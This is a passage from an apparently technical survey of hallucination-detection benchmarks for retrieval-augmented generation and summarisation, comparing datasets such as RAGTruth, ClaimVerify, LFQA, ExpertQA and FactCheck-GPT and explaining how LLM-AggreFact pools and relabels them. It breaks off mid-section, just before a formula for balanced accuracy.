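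The new labels change how some checkers look. RT4CHART splits a response into claims and compares each one with overlapping pieces of the source, then with the whole source. It flags the response if any claim fails. *LettuceDetect* (2025) introduced a small checker that labels a response word by word after training on RAGTruth's original annotations. Vectara's checker is a commercial product that gives each response a single score. Yu and colleagues tested all three on whole responses (in %):

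| Checker | RAGTruth++: precision | Recall | F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 92.0 | 84.5 |
| Vectara | 100.0 | 26.9 | 42.4 | 89.4 | 60.8 | 72.4 |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1 | 23.3 | 37.1 | 90.7 | 54.5 | 68.1 |

LettuceDetect's flags are nearly always right, but it misses most of the unsupported responses in RAGTruth++. This is likely partly because the same kinds of error were unmarked in its training data. Vectara's recall is almost as low, however, so the training labels are probably not the whole explanation.

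RT4CHART's scores come from running it with GPT-4o mini, which cost about one cent per response. With the stronger GLM-4.7, RT4CHART's F1 rose to 88.7 on RAGTruth++ but fell to 79.5 on RAGTruth-Enhance, where it had a recall of 99.2% and a precision of 66.3%. An F1 of 79.5 isn't much better than the score of about 75 that flagging everything would give.

F1 scores can be much lower for spans than for whole responses. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini directly for the unsupported spans in RAGTruth++, it scored 72.7 for whole responses and 8.1 for spans. RT4CHART, using the same model, scored 77.6 for whole responses and 40.4 for spans.

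### Newer responses and checkers

Researchers still use RAGTruth partly because it has few alternatives. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public benchmark its authors know of with human annotations of retrieval-augmented answers detailed enough to test checkers word by word.

Some researchers have added responses from later models to RAGTruth. Yeh and colleagues used an extended test set with labelled responses from Llama-3-8B. *LEMON* (2026) added responses from Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, but used another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to label them. In a small sample, the labelling model mostly erred by flagging too much and rarely missed a clear error. The original human labels tend to miss errors instead, so comparing the two sets could make the newer models look worse than they are. Verdha's *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG applications* (2025) used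 language models to translate RAGTruth into other languages, mainly German, to train checkers for those languages.

LUMINA, one recent checker, uses signals from inside the model instead of comparing texts. It measures how much the model's next-word predictions change when random documents replace the real ones, and how late in the model's processing its prediction for each word settles. LUMINA treats a response as suspect if it depends little on the documents and heavily on the model's own knowledge. Without training on labels, LUMINA had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.86 on RAGTruth, depending on the model.

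In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models to check each name, number and noun phrase against the retrieved passages. Their best AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.88. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) used only question-answering data to train a small checker to reason, yet the checker's F1 on the data-to-text task rose from 72.2 to 81.4. *SOPO* (2026) also prompts the checker to reason step by step before it lists the unsupported spans.

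It is hard to tell from these scores how much checkers have improved. Jia and colleagues' best F1 for whole responses was 76.9, slightly below the 78.7 that Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 with a checker built on the same model, Llama-2-13B. But the studies don't all use the same part of the data. *CORTEX* and *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cover only question answering, and *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* leaves out the data-to-text task because its inputs aren't ordinary text. That task has by far the most errors, so a high F1 is much harder to reach without it.

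## How do tests built from summaries differ from tests built from retrieval-augmented answers?

A summariser works from one known document, which should support everything it writes. A retrieval-augmented system has to find its documents, and it may find only part of the evidence, retrieve irrelevant pages, or attach a relevant page to the wrong sentence. An unsupported claim in a summary is therefore nearly always a writing error, since the summariser had the evidence and departed from it. In a retrieval-augmented answer, it can also be a search error, where the attached document doesn't settle the claim but another might.

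LLM-AggreFact includes four more datasets that involve search. ClaimVerify and LFQA contain answers from systems that cite or read web pages, FactCheck-GPT contains facts that ChatGPT wrote and a program then looked up, and ExpertQA contains both kinds.

### Writing errors and search errors

*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the work behind LFQA, contains examples of both kinds of error. The researchers gave language models documents and questions and had people check the answers. One question was how seismologists tell a natural earthquake from one that people caused. According to the documents, explosions produce larger P waves relative to S waves (two types of seismic wave) than earthquakes do. The model's answer reversed this. This is a writing error because the model had been given the correct fact.

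Another question was why a film or programme seems to go by faster the second time. The retrieved documents explained only that time passes quickly for busy people. The answer claimed that the brain uses information more efficiently on a second viewing. That may be true, but none of the documents mentioned second viewings.

In the second example, the search failed and the model then supplied the missing information itself. This combination is common. Chen and colleagues examined 107 sentences that annotators had marked as unsupported, all from answers that models wrote after being given documents. They attributed 15 to annotation mistakes. Of the other 92, 50 came from answers whose documents did not contain what the question asked for. A poor search was involved in about half of the errors, although the models could have avoided them by keeping to the documents.

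An editor can cut or correct an unsupported sentence in a summary. That remedy doesn't suit post-hoc grounding, where the text is written from memory and an irrelevant page doesn't show a writing error. Cutting every unsupported sentence from such a text would remove many true statements that a second search could have confirmed.

The two kinds of test overlap a little. TofuEval had models write summaries on marginal topics even when the transcript lacked the necessary information, which is much like having a model answer a question from the wrong search results.

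### ClaimVerify: do the cited pages support the sentence?

ClaimVerify comes from an audit of four search engines that write answers with citations. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

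Thirty-four crowd workers judged the answers, usually one worker per answer. They first set aside sentences that made no claim about the world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" Every other sentence needed a source, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". The workers then decided whether the cited pages, taken together, fully supported each sentence, and rated each citation separately as giving full, partial or no support. LLM-AggreFact uses the yes-or-no label for whether each sentence was fully supported.

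The workers judged each sentence against its cited pages together, which affects whether the sentence counts as supported. Suppose a sentence says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but Liu and colleagues count it as supported because the two pages together do. A benchmark that pairs the sentence with one page at a time would instead contain two unsupported items.

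It can be hard to tell what caused an error in an answer with citations. One sentence in an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope said that the telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, as well as the Pillars of Creation, and cited two pages. On the first page, NASA reported that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet, which is a different achievement. The engine may have paraphrased that page incorrectly, or it may have taken the claim from elsewhere and attached the wrong citation, but the label is the same in both cases.

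Citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences across the four engines, ranging from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai. Yet just 27% of ClaimVerify's test items are unsupported. The most likely reason for the gap is that many sentences, especially YouChat's, had no citation. These counted against the engines in the audit, but they can't be test items because there is no document to check them against. Anyone who uses ClaimVerify to choose a checker for cited answers therefore needs a separate check for missing citations, which a simple program can do.

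Some supported sentences are also useless as answers. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. Copying like this produces poor answers even though the citations are good. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations of the four engines, but the workers rated its answers the least useful.

### LFQA: the same questions with different documents

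For the human labels in LFQA, Chen and colleagues took 100 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Three models answered them: GPT-3.5; Alpaca, a small open model; and WebGPT, which OpenAI had trained to search the web and write from what it found. Each set of documents had three or four passages of about 100 words each.

Ten crowd workers labelled the answers, with three judging each sentence as supported, partially supported or not supported. Chen and colleagues used the majority label and discarded the 3.4% of cases in which all three disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, higher than in WiCE or REVEAL.

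The researchers varied the documents as well as the models:

| Model | Documents it had when writing | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Found by WebGPT | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | Found by WebGPT | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | Chosen by people | 73% |
| Alpaca | Found by WebGPT | 61% |
| Alpaca | None | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 22% |

The workers compared the last two sets of answers with WebGPT's documents, which the models had never seen. GPT-3.5's support rate fell from 85% to 22% as a result, but its answers weren't necessarily worse. Chen and colleagues point out that a question can have several valid answers, and different documents may support them.

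Answers based on documents that people had chosen were less supported than answers based on documents that WebGPT had found, probably because the human-chosen documents contained less of the information needed. In a sample of 20 questions, WebGPT's documents were sufficient to answer 17, and the human-chosen ones only 10.

About a third of LFQA's sentences come from answers written without documents, but going by the published percentages, those answers contain about two thirds of the unsupported sentences. Chen and colleagues also generated answers from randomly selected documents. *MiniCheck* describes some of LFQA's answers as being of this kind, but Chen and colleagues list no human labels for them and judged them only with an entailment model. The mismatches in LFQA are therefore between answers and documents on the same question, which makes them harder to detect than mismatches with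 random documents would be.

Answer sentences also depend more on the question than summary sentences do on the topic. In *MiniCheck*'s rewriting test, GPT-4 changed 57% of the sentences in LFQA and 47% in ExpertQA, the highest shares of the seven datasets. The rewriting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy on LFQA from 83.1% to 86.4%, but most of the small checkers' scores hardly changed.

### ExpertQA: judgements from the people who asked

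For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited people in 32 fields who had formal training and at least three years of work experience. These experts wrote 2,177 questions that had come up in their work or that they were curious about. One lawyer asked whether a court can consider illegally obtained evidence if it points directly to the defendant's guilt.

The answers came from six systems. Five used GPT-4, and the sixth was Bing Chat:

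| How the system found its sources | Answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote first, and a search followed (two versions) | 802 |
| A search came first, and GPT-4 wrote from the results (two versions) | 731 |
| Bing Chat | 470 |
| GPT-4 gave web addresses from memory | 174 |

Then 92% of the experts judged answers to at least one of their own questions, sentence by sentence. They recorded whether the evidence supported each sentence and, separately, whether the sentence was correct and the source reliable. An expert could therefore mark a sentence as correct but unsupported. LLM-AggreFact keeps only the support labels, so its users can't distinguish these sentences from invented claims.

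Systems that searched before answering left 18% of the claims that needed a citation without one. Systems that searched afterwards gave a citation for every claim, but more of those citations supported the claim only partially. When GPT-4 cited from memory, it often named plausible sites, such as nasa.gov for astronomy, but more than 60% of the time the content of the page was completely different.

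Malaviya and colleagues also ran an entailment model on claims that the experts had marked as fully supported. The model's average score was 0.78 out of 1 when GPT-4 had written the claim from Google results, but 0.24 when the Google search came afterwards. Text written from a page tends to follow its wording, so the support is easy to recognise. A page found later may support the claim in quite different words, or in a way that only a reader with some background knowledge would recognise.

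For example, one claim was that baking soda or calcium carbonate raises the pH of water. The page said that alkalis do this and mentioned baking soda, but not calcium carbonate. An expert accepted the claim, presumably knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali, but the entailment model rejected it. Labels like this are probably one reason all checkers score low on ExpertQA.

### FactCheck-GPT: facts first, evidence afterwards

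For *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Reddy and colleagues (2023) looked for answers that contained errors. They collected hallucinations that ChatGPT users had posted on Twitter, wrote similar questions, and added answers that an automatic fact-checker had rated as mostly unsupported. The final dataset has 94 ChatGPT answers.

The researchers split the answers into 678 atomic facts, rewrote them to stand alone, and set aside 17 that were opinions or not claims. For each of the other 661, a program searched Google and selected the five most relevant passages, which gave 3,305 fact-passage pairs. Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, worked in teams of two to mark each passage as fully supporting the fact, partially supporting it, refuting it, or irrelevant.

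More than half of the passages were irrelevant. For 222 of the facts, a third of the total, the annotators could not reach a verdict from the five passages and had to search for evidence themselves. They found that 125 of these facts were true and 76 were false, and could not settle the remaining 21. A checker that flagged all 222 as unsupported would have been right about the passages, even though most of those facts were true.

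Across the benchmark as a whole, most unsupported pairs match a true fact with a passage that fails to support it. Wang and colleagues judged 159 facts false and left 30 undecided, so about 71% were true, but about 79% of the pairs in LLM-AggreFact's copy are unsupported. With five passages per fact, the false and undecided facts can account for at most 945 of the roughly 2,470 unsupported pairs. At least 1,500, or about 60%, must therefore involve true facts.

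### The test sets compared

The table covers the test sets in LLM-AggreFact. The sizes, lengths and shares come from *MiniCheck*, except for RAGTruth, whose counts come from *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on a newer fact-checking system. Lengths are average word counts.

| Test set | Unit | Who wrote the claims | Evidence | Annotators | Items | Document length | Claim length | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
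| AggreFact-CNN | Summary | Trained summarisers | News article | Mixed: crowd workers, students, researchers | 558 | 563 | 58 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | Summary (one sentence) | Trained summarisers | News article | Mixed, as above | 558 | 370 | 25 | 49% |
| TofuEval, interviews | Sentence | Language models | Transcript | Linguists | 726 | 922 | 21 | 24% |
| TofuEval, meetings | Sentence | Language models | Transcript | Linguists | 772 | 915 | 22 | 19% |
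| WiCE | Sentence | Wikipedia editors | Web pages the editors cited | Crowd workers | 358 | 1,683 | 28 | 69% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentence | Search engines | Web pages the engines cited | Crowd workers | 1,088 | 1,841 | 22 | 27% |
| LFQA | Sentence | Language models | Web passages, which some of the models never saw | Crowd workers | 1,911 | 380 | 25 | 41% |
| ExpertQA | Sentence | GPT-4, Bing Chat | Web pages from before or after writing | The experts who asked | 3,702 | 506 | 29 | 20% |
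| RAGTruth | Sentence | Language models | Passages, articles or business data in the prompt | Hired graduates | 16,371 | – | – | 8% |
| REVEAL | Reasoning step | Language models | Wikipedia paragraphs found afterwards | Trained annotators | 1,710 | 103 | 11 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic fact | ChatGPT | Web passages found afterwards | Researchers and students | 1,566 | 100 | 13 | 76% |

RAGTruth's annotators marked spans in whole responses. The pool has about six items for each of the 2,700 test responses, so it evidently splits the responses into sentences. This helps explain why only 8% of the items are unsupported, when over a third of the test responses contain an error. *LettuceDetect* gives the average length of a RAGTruth example as 801 tokens, perhaps 600 words, apparently counting the source and response together.

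The share of unsupported claims depends heavily on how researchers built each test set. In sets built from summaries, it mostly reflects how often the summariser made mistakes. In REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, it also depends on the quality of the search and on how many passages the researchers paired with each claim. If Wang and colleagues had kept only the best passage for each fact in FactCheck-GPT, the share would presumably have been much lower, even with the same text from ChatGPT. WiCE's share is high because Kamoi and colleagues filtered out claims that looked easy to support.

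### What each set mainly tests

Checkers rank very differently on WiCE and ClaimVerify, even though both require a checker to find evidence in pages of well over 1,500 words. GPT-4 scored 80.4% on WiCE and 67.6% on ClaimVerify, while one of the small *MiniCheck* models, built on RoBERTa, scored 67.6% on WiCE and 77.4% on ClaimVerify.

The difference may come from how the claims were written. Liu and colleagues found that search engines often copied or closely paraphrased their sources, so the main task in ClaimVerify is to find the right passage in a long page, and its wording then tends to match the claim. Wikipedia editors usually rephrase their sources, and most claims in WiCE require some inference as well as a search, which gives a large general model more of an advantage.

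For the other sets, it helps to look separately at how many unsupported claims a checker catches and how many supported ones it accepts. *GauntletScore* reports both for its system (in %). The second column gives the main demand of each set, judging by how its errors arose:

| Test set | Main demand | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Noticing subtle distortions | 57.9 | 95.0 |
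| TofuEval, interviews | Noticing subtle distortions | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| ExpertQA | Inference with specialist knowledge | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| ClaimVerify | Searching long pages | 69.2 | 85.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | Noticing added details in reworded text | 85.0 | 64.9 |
| REVEAL | Rejecting irrelevant evidence | 85.3 | 96.0 |
| LFQA | Rejecting evidence the writer never saw | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Rejecting irrelevant evidence | 88.9 | 72.9 |
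| RAGTruth | Noticing added details | 90.8 | 84.9 |

Distortions in summaries were much harder to catch than mismatched evidence. The system missed about four in ten unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN and TofuEval's interviews, but only about one in seven or fewer in REVEAL, LFQA and FactCheck-GPT. Most of a distorted summary still matches its document, whereas an irrelevant passage usually lacks the main point of the claim altogether. (AggreFact-CNN's figure is rough, because the set has only 57 unsupported summaries and each one is worth nearly two points.)

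The system had almost the same balanced accuracy on the two news sets, about 76% on AggreFact-CNN and 75% on AggreFact-XSum, but it made opposite mistakes. It was too lenient on the CNN/DailyMail summaries. On the XSum summaries, it caught most of the errors but also rejected a third of the correct summaries.

The system rejected more than a quarter of the supported facts in FactCheck-GPT, so the benchmark is harder than its many irrelevant passages suggest. ChatGPT wrote those facts without seeing the passages, so their wording may differ more from the passages than it does in LFQA, where most supported sentences come from models that had the documents. This can't be the whole explanation, because REVEAL's claims were also written before their evidence was found, and the system accepted 96% of the supported ones.

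### Which set to consult

TofuEval is the best benchmark to start with when choosing a checker for summaries of meetings or interviews. Its claims come from prompted language models, as most summaries now do, and its errors are mostly the kind summarisers make. For news, both halves of AggreFact are relevant, but the CNN/DailyMail half is closer to an ordinary summary of a few sentences. The share of unsupported claims a checker catches is more informative here than its overall score, because checkers tend to accept distorted summaries.

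ClaimVerify is the closest match for a search engine that cites web pages. WiCE is a useful addition if the answers combine facts rather than paraphrase them. ExpertQA is useful if the users are specialists, although its labels allow more background knowledge than a strict checker would. *AttributionBench* (2024), another pooled benchmark of cited answers, also draws on ExpertQA, LFQA and the labels behind ClaimVerify, so a checker's scores on both pools partly reflect the same data.

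RAGTruth is the best match for an assistant that answers only from documents its user supplies, because its models had the source in the prompt and, for questions, were told to keep to it. LFQA's overall score is less relevant because most of its unsupported sentences come from answers written without documents. Its roughly 2,500 sentences that models wrote with documents would make a better test. REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT suit cases where a model writes from memory and a program looks for evidence later.

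None of these test sets includes very long documents. Even ClaimVerify's pages average about 1,840 words, and many contracts and technical manuals are far longer. A developer whose assistant reads such files will need to label some examples of that length.

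## How does LLM-AggreFact combine the datasets, and what is lost?

Before 2024, researchers mostly treated checking summaries, cited answers and answers written from memory as separate problems, each with its own tests. But the checker's task is the same in all three cases. *MiniCheck* calls this task "fact-checking on grounding documents", and LLM-AggreFact pools existing datasets to test it across all three.

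The separate tests had also made checkers hard to compare. Researchers had mainly tested small trained checkers, such as SummaC and QAFactEval, on summaries, while they had mainly tested prompted language models on cited answers and answers generated from memory. Developers therefore had little evidence about whether a cheap trained checker could replace GPT-4 for checking cited answers.

### Which datasets qualify

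LLM-AggreFact includes only public datasets that consist of documents, claims and human labels. The errors also had to occur naturally, which rules out datasets where someone planted errors or told a model to make them. WiCE is the only dataset in the benchmark with human-written claims.

These rules set no minimum for the annotators' expertise or agreement. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard page credits "expert annotators", but crowd workers labelled WiCE, ClaimVerify and LFQA.

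LLM-AggreFact includes only parts of some datasets. It takes only the FTSOTA summaries from AggreFact, on the grounds that errors by newer summarisers are harder to detect, although AggreFact's results showed this for CNN/DailyMail but not for XSum. It also leaves out the claims and evidence that ExpertQA's experts had edited, and the inference steps in REVEAL.

*MiniCheck* excludes three well-known datasets from LLM-AggreFact. It leaves out HaluEval and SummEdits because they contain errors that language models were instructed to make. FActScore has natural errors and human labels for atomic facts in biographies, but its annotators may have consulted different articles from the ones a search retrieves for the checker. They could have marked a fact as true when the checker's article doesn't mention it, and the label would then be wrong for a grounding test.

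There is now good evidence for excluding HaluEval. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a small model to detect errors in each of three datasets, and also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do so without training. The table shows F1 scores for finding unsupported answers:

| Dataset | Errors | Trained model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
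| HaluEval | Made on instruction | 99.6 | 82.5 |
| RAGTruth (question answering) | Natural | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 66.3 | 69.4 |

Half of HaluEval's answers are unsupported, compared with about a third or fewer in the other two datasets, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. But this doesn't easily explain the trained model's 17-point lead over the prompted one. More likely, deliberately written errors have a recognisable style, which a model can learn from examples without getting better at comparing a claim with a document. On TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues built, the trained model did no better than the prompted one.

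The evidence on SummEdits is less direct. *MiniCheck* used SummEdits' editing method to make training data, and the resulting model did worse than guessing on claims that required facts from several sentences. Those test claims were also artificial, so the result shows only that training on one kind of artificial error may not help with another.

### Splits and labels

AggreFact, TofuEval, WiCE and ClaimVerify keep their original development and test sets. *MiniCheck* randomly split REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT, ExpertQA and LFQA in half, keeping all responses to the same question in the same half. Otherwise, a checker could be tuned on one model's answer to a question and tested on another model's answer to it.

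The next step was to reduce every set of labels to two:

| Dataset | Original labels | Counted as supported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, TofuEval, ClaimVerify | Two labels already | Supported |
| WiCE, LFQA | Supported, partially supported, not supported | Supported |
| ExpertQA | Complete, partial or incomplete support | Complete |
| REVEAL | Full support, partial support, no support, contradicted | Full support |
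| FactCheck-GPT | Complete support, partial support, refuted, irrelevant | Complete support |

RAGTruth was a later addition, the eleventh dataset. Its annotators marked unsupported spans, and the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard page doesn't describe how these were converted into labels for single claims. The obvious rule would be to label a sentence unsupported if it contains any part of a marked span.

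Adding RAGTruth greatly enlarged the pool, which had 28,029 items from the original ten datasets. lytang's *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact*, a page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists about 59,700 items for the December 2024 version, so RAGTruth presumably makes up more than half of the current release. A score that counted every item equally would mostly measure performance on RAGTruth.

### A partially supported claim

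A Wikipedia sentence shows what the conversion does. It reports that the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people, was housing more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan. *MiniCheck* uses it as a training example, with documents that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose, but the pool treats its own claims in the same way. The table applies WiCE's three labels to the sentence and then converts them:

| Document | Over 5,000 staying there | Capacity of 3,000 | WiCE's label | Pool's label |
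|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over 5,000 people from the caravan are camping there; the stadium held 1,500 before a renovation doubled its capacity | Supported | Supported | Supported | 1 |
| B: over 5,000 people from the caravan are camping there; the stadium originally held 1,500 | Supported | Unsupported | Partially supported | 0 |
| C: a group of unstated size is camping there; the stadium held 1,500 before its capacity doubled | Unsupported | Supported | Partially supported | 0 |

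With document B, an editor would only have to delete the stadium's capacity from the sentence to make it fully supported. In the pool, the sentence still gets a 0, the same label it would get with an article about a different stadium or one reporting that only 200 people were camping there.

### Is one document enough?

*MiniCheck* makes two assumptions so that each item can pair one document with one claim. The first is that a single document can support the whole claim, so a claim with several documents counts as supported only if at least one of them supports all of it.

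This fails for the stadium sentence if a search finds documents B and C but not A. B gives the number of people and C gives the capacity, so each supports only half of the sentence, and the sentence counts as unsupported. Together they support all of it, so if B and C were joined into one text, the right label would be 1.

Some of the datasets avoid this problem because their documents were already joined, so a claim can draw on several sources without breaking the assumption. ExpertQA pairs each sentence with all its cited or retrieved documents, and LFQA's average document is about as long as its three or four retrieved passages combined. REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT present one passage at a time, so a fact that needs two passages counts as unsupported by either one.

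### Can a sentence be checked alone?

The second assumption, that a checker can judge each sentence without the ones before it, is plainly untrue of many sentences, such as those that start with "he" or "this". *MiniCheck* tested whether rewriting claims so that they stand alone, known as decontextualisation, would raise scores. GPT-4 rewrote the claims in seven of the test sets, using the preceding sentences as context, and the checkers then judged the new versions.

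The table shows how many claims changed, and the balanced accuracy of GPT-4 and the best *MiniCheck* model before and after (in %):

| Test set | Claims changed | GPT-4: before | After | *MiniCheck* model: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 11 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 33 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| TofuEval, meetings | 33 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 | 75.6 |
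| ClaimVerify | 35 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| WiCE | 39 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.7 |
| ExpertQA | 47 | 59.2 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| LFQA | 57 | 83.1 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |

Rewriting the claims left GPT-4's average over the whole pool at about 75.3% and raised the cost from $107 to $161. None of the other seven checkers improved on average, and the largest loss was 1.4 points. The only sign that rewriting can help is GPT-4's gain on LFQA, the dataset where the most claims changed.

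These results are probably due to the document usually supplying the context that the sentence lacks. If a transcript is about one travel expert, a checker can infer who "he" is. A search engine has only the sentence to work with, because no document has been found yet, and "He was 25 years old" could match pages about many people. This is why *MiniCheck* still describes the step as crucial for retrieval, and predicts that it will matter more as models' answers become more complex.

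In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from the 11 datasets and three others, and had a language model read each claim without its document. They discarded about 42% of the examples because the model classified the claims as ambiguous or unverifiable. One discarded claim was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't identify what "this" is.

This doesn't mean that 42% of the labels are wrong. The annotators of TofuEval and WiCE, for example, could read the surrounding text. But they labeled each sentence as they understood it in context, and the checker doesn't see that text. Some of a checker's apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings of a sentence that is unclear on its own.

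Giving the checker the surrounding text is a risky alternative to rewriting claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, added the original question and full answer to claims in JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark. One open model, LLM-jp-4, then labelled 93% of the claims as supported, up from 54%, and its macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 37.0. It seems to have treated the rest of the answer as evidence, although it was instructed to use that text only to resolve references. The other three open models had similar losses, while GPT-5.1 lost about 6 points and Claude Sonnet 5 about 1. A program had already rewritten these claims to stand alone, so the extra text could do little except distract the models.

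### What the labels leave out

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) list four fields for each item in the release: the name of the dataset, the document, the claim and the label. The original datasets contain much more:

| Detail | Datasets that record it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of support | WiCE, REVEAL, LFQA, ExpertQA, FactCheck-GPT | Telling one bad detail from a wholly unsupported claim |
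| Contradiction or absence | REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT, RAGTruth, TofuEval | Deciding whether to correct a claim or search again |
| Type of error | TofuEval, RAGTruth, parts of AggreFact | Finding a checker's blind spots |
| Location | RAGTruth, WiCE | Highlighting the words at fault |
| Severity | RAGTruth | Dealing with the worst errors first |
| Logical correctness | REVEAL | Finding faulty inferences |
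| Importance to the question | FactCheck-GPT | Giving more weight to errors in the main answer |

For many users, the most serious loss is probably the distinction between claims that the source contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. Contradictions are rare in the pool, so merging the two hardly affects the scores, but they may be more common elsewhere. In JSFactCheckBench, which covers questions about misleading social media posts, 250 claims conflict with the evidence and another 559 have too little evidence to settle them. Labeling both kinds "unsupported" would hide from users that the evidence contradicts nearly a third of them.

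Checkers' accuracy can also depend on how important a claim is. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were about 4 to 12 points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. A pool that gives every claim the same weight can't reveal this kind of pattern.

The four fields also don't identify the response a sentence came from or the model that generated it. Sentences about the same article may come from different summaries. Someone who wants to add the missing context, or compare checkers on text from newer and older models, has to match the items to the original datasets by their text.

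Some researchers use the original datasets instead of LLM-AggreFact. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses RAGTruth as its main test because it is the only one of the paper's three benchmarks with both human-marked spans and error types.

Researchers can also get such details by constructing the errors themselves. Bai and colleagues had language models write claims from a document and find the sentences that supported each one, then introduced errors of known types. Every error therefore comes with its type and the relevant evidence. Because the errors are planted, the dataset would not qualify for LLM-AggreFact, and the HaluEval results are a reason to be wary of high scores on it.

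### Evidence in several places

*MiniCheck* acknowledges that none of its datasets requires a checker to combine evidence from widely separated passages or different documents. Seo and colleagues partly filled this gap by adding HoVer, whose claims require several steps of reasoning. They also added SciFact, which has scientific claims, and CoverBench, which has complex formats.

*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, with claims about 80 real databases where the evidence for a claim can be spread over several tables and millions of records. No model can read that much text, so a checker has to write a program that queries the data. More than half of the 30 language models tested were right less than 55% of the time.

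JSFactCheckBench tests whether models can find the right page among up to ten candidates, more than whether they can combine information from several. When the six models were given the deciding passage, their macro-F1 scores were within 8 points of one another. When they had to find that passage among the pages, the range grew to 25 points. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost as well with several pages as with one, so having to find the passage mainly separates weaker models from stronger ones.

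*MedFact* (2025) contains 7,409 Chinese medical claims from a language model's answers. For each claim, a language model extracts the relevant sentences from three web pages and merges them into one passage. The evidence can therefore come from several pages, but the checker still reads a single short text, and any mistake in the merging becomes part of the evidence.

TRIVIA+ would help test detectors on long documents. Its average source is about 9,300 characters (roughly 1,500 words), slightly shorter than the average page in ClaimVerify, but its longest has 94,000 characters, perhaps 15,000 words. All six detectors that Chen and colleagues tested scored 9 to 23 F1 points lower on sources over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. TRIVIA+ also has natural errors and human labels for each sentence, and it separates "Contradicted" from "Not Mentioned", so it would be a good candidate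 for the pool.

### Other languages

All of LLM-AggreFact is in English. *MiniCheck* (2024) explains that it did not test other languages because they lacked human-labelled model output. Such data now exists, although *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), which trained detectors for 30 European languages, still describes the field as mainly focused on English.

JSFactCheckBench is the closest Japanese counterpart to LLM-AggreFact. It has 1,913 claims from language models' answers, and three annotators labeled each one. The labels cost about $7.50 per claim, which helps explain why such datasets are small. Mu-SHROOM covers 14 languages and marks unsupported spans. Its test set has 1,902 items, with only about 100 to 150 for most languages, according to *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025). *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) has detailed error labels in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi.

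Not all of these would meet the pool's rules. *MUCH* (2025) covers English, French, Spanish and German, but a model labelled its claims and people checked only some of them. *MUCH* also reports that judging some answers required pages other than the one Mu-SHROOM links to the question. Much the same problem kept FActScore out of the pool.

English results may not carry over to other languages, especially when the evidence is poor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested language models on 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian, with evidence that was either intact or deliberately degraded. Even in English, misleading edits cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 80% to 17%, and the losses were larger in languages with less training data. Machine-translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English removed much, but not all,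 of the difference.

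## Why are checkers compared by balanced accuracy averaged over many datasets?

The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard calculates a checker's balanced accuracy, itself an average of two rates, on each of eleven datasets, then averages the results with equal weight. Both averages make it harder for a checker to get a high score just by doing well on the most common label or the largest datasets, but both also have drawbacks.

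### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. AggreFact-CNN has 501 supported and 57 unsupported summaries, so a checker that accepts everything without reading it has an accuracy of 90%. The formula for balanced accuracy is:

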